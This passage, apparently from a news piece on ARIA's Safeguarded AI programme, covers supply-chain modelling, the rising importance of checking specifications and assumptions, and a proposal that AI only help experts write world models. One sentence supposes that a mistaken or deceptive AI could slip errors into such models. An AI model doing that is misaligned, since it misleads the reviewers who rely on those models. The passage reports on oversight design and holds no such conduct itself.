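The first round of physical projects will continue to completion. ARIA also supports a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains work. A prover can't supply this kind of knowledge by itself.

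Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new plan published in May 2026, predicts that this knowledge will matter more as proofs become easier. Trust will then rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to check these carefully. The programme is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann's earlier reply to critics proposes that AI should help experts write world models but not write them alone, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could introduce errors.
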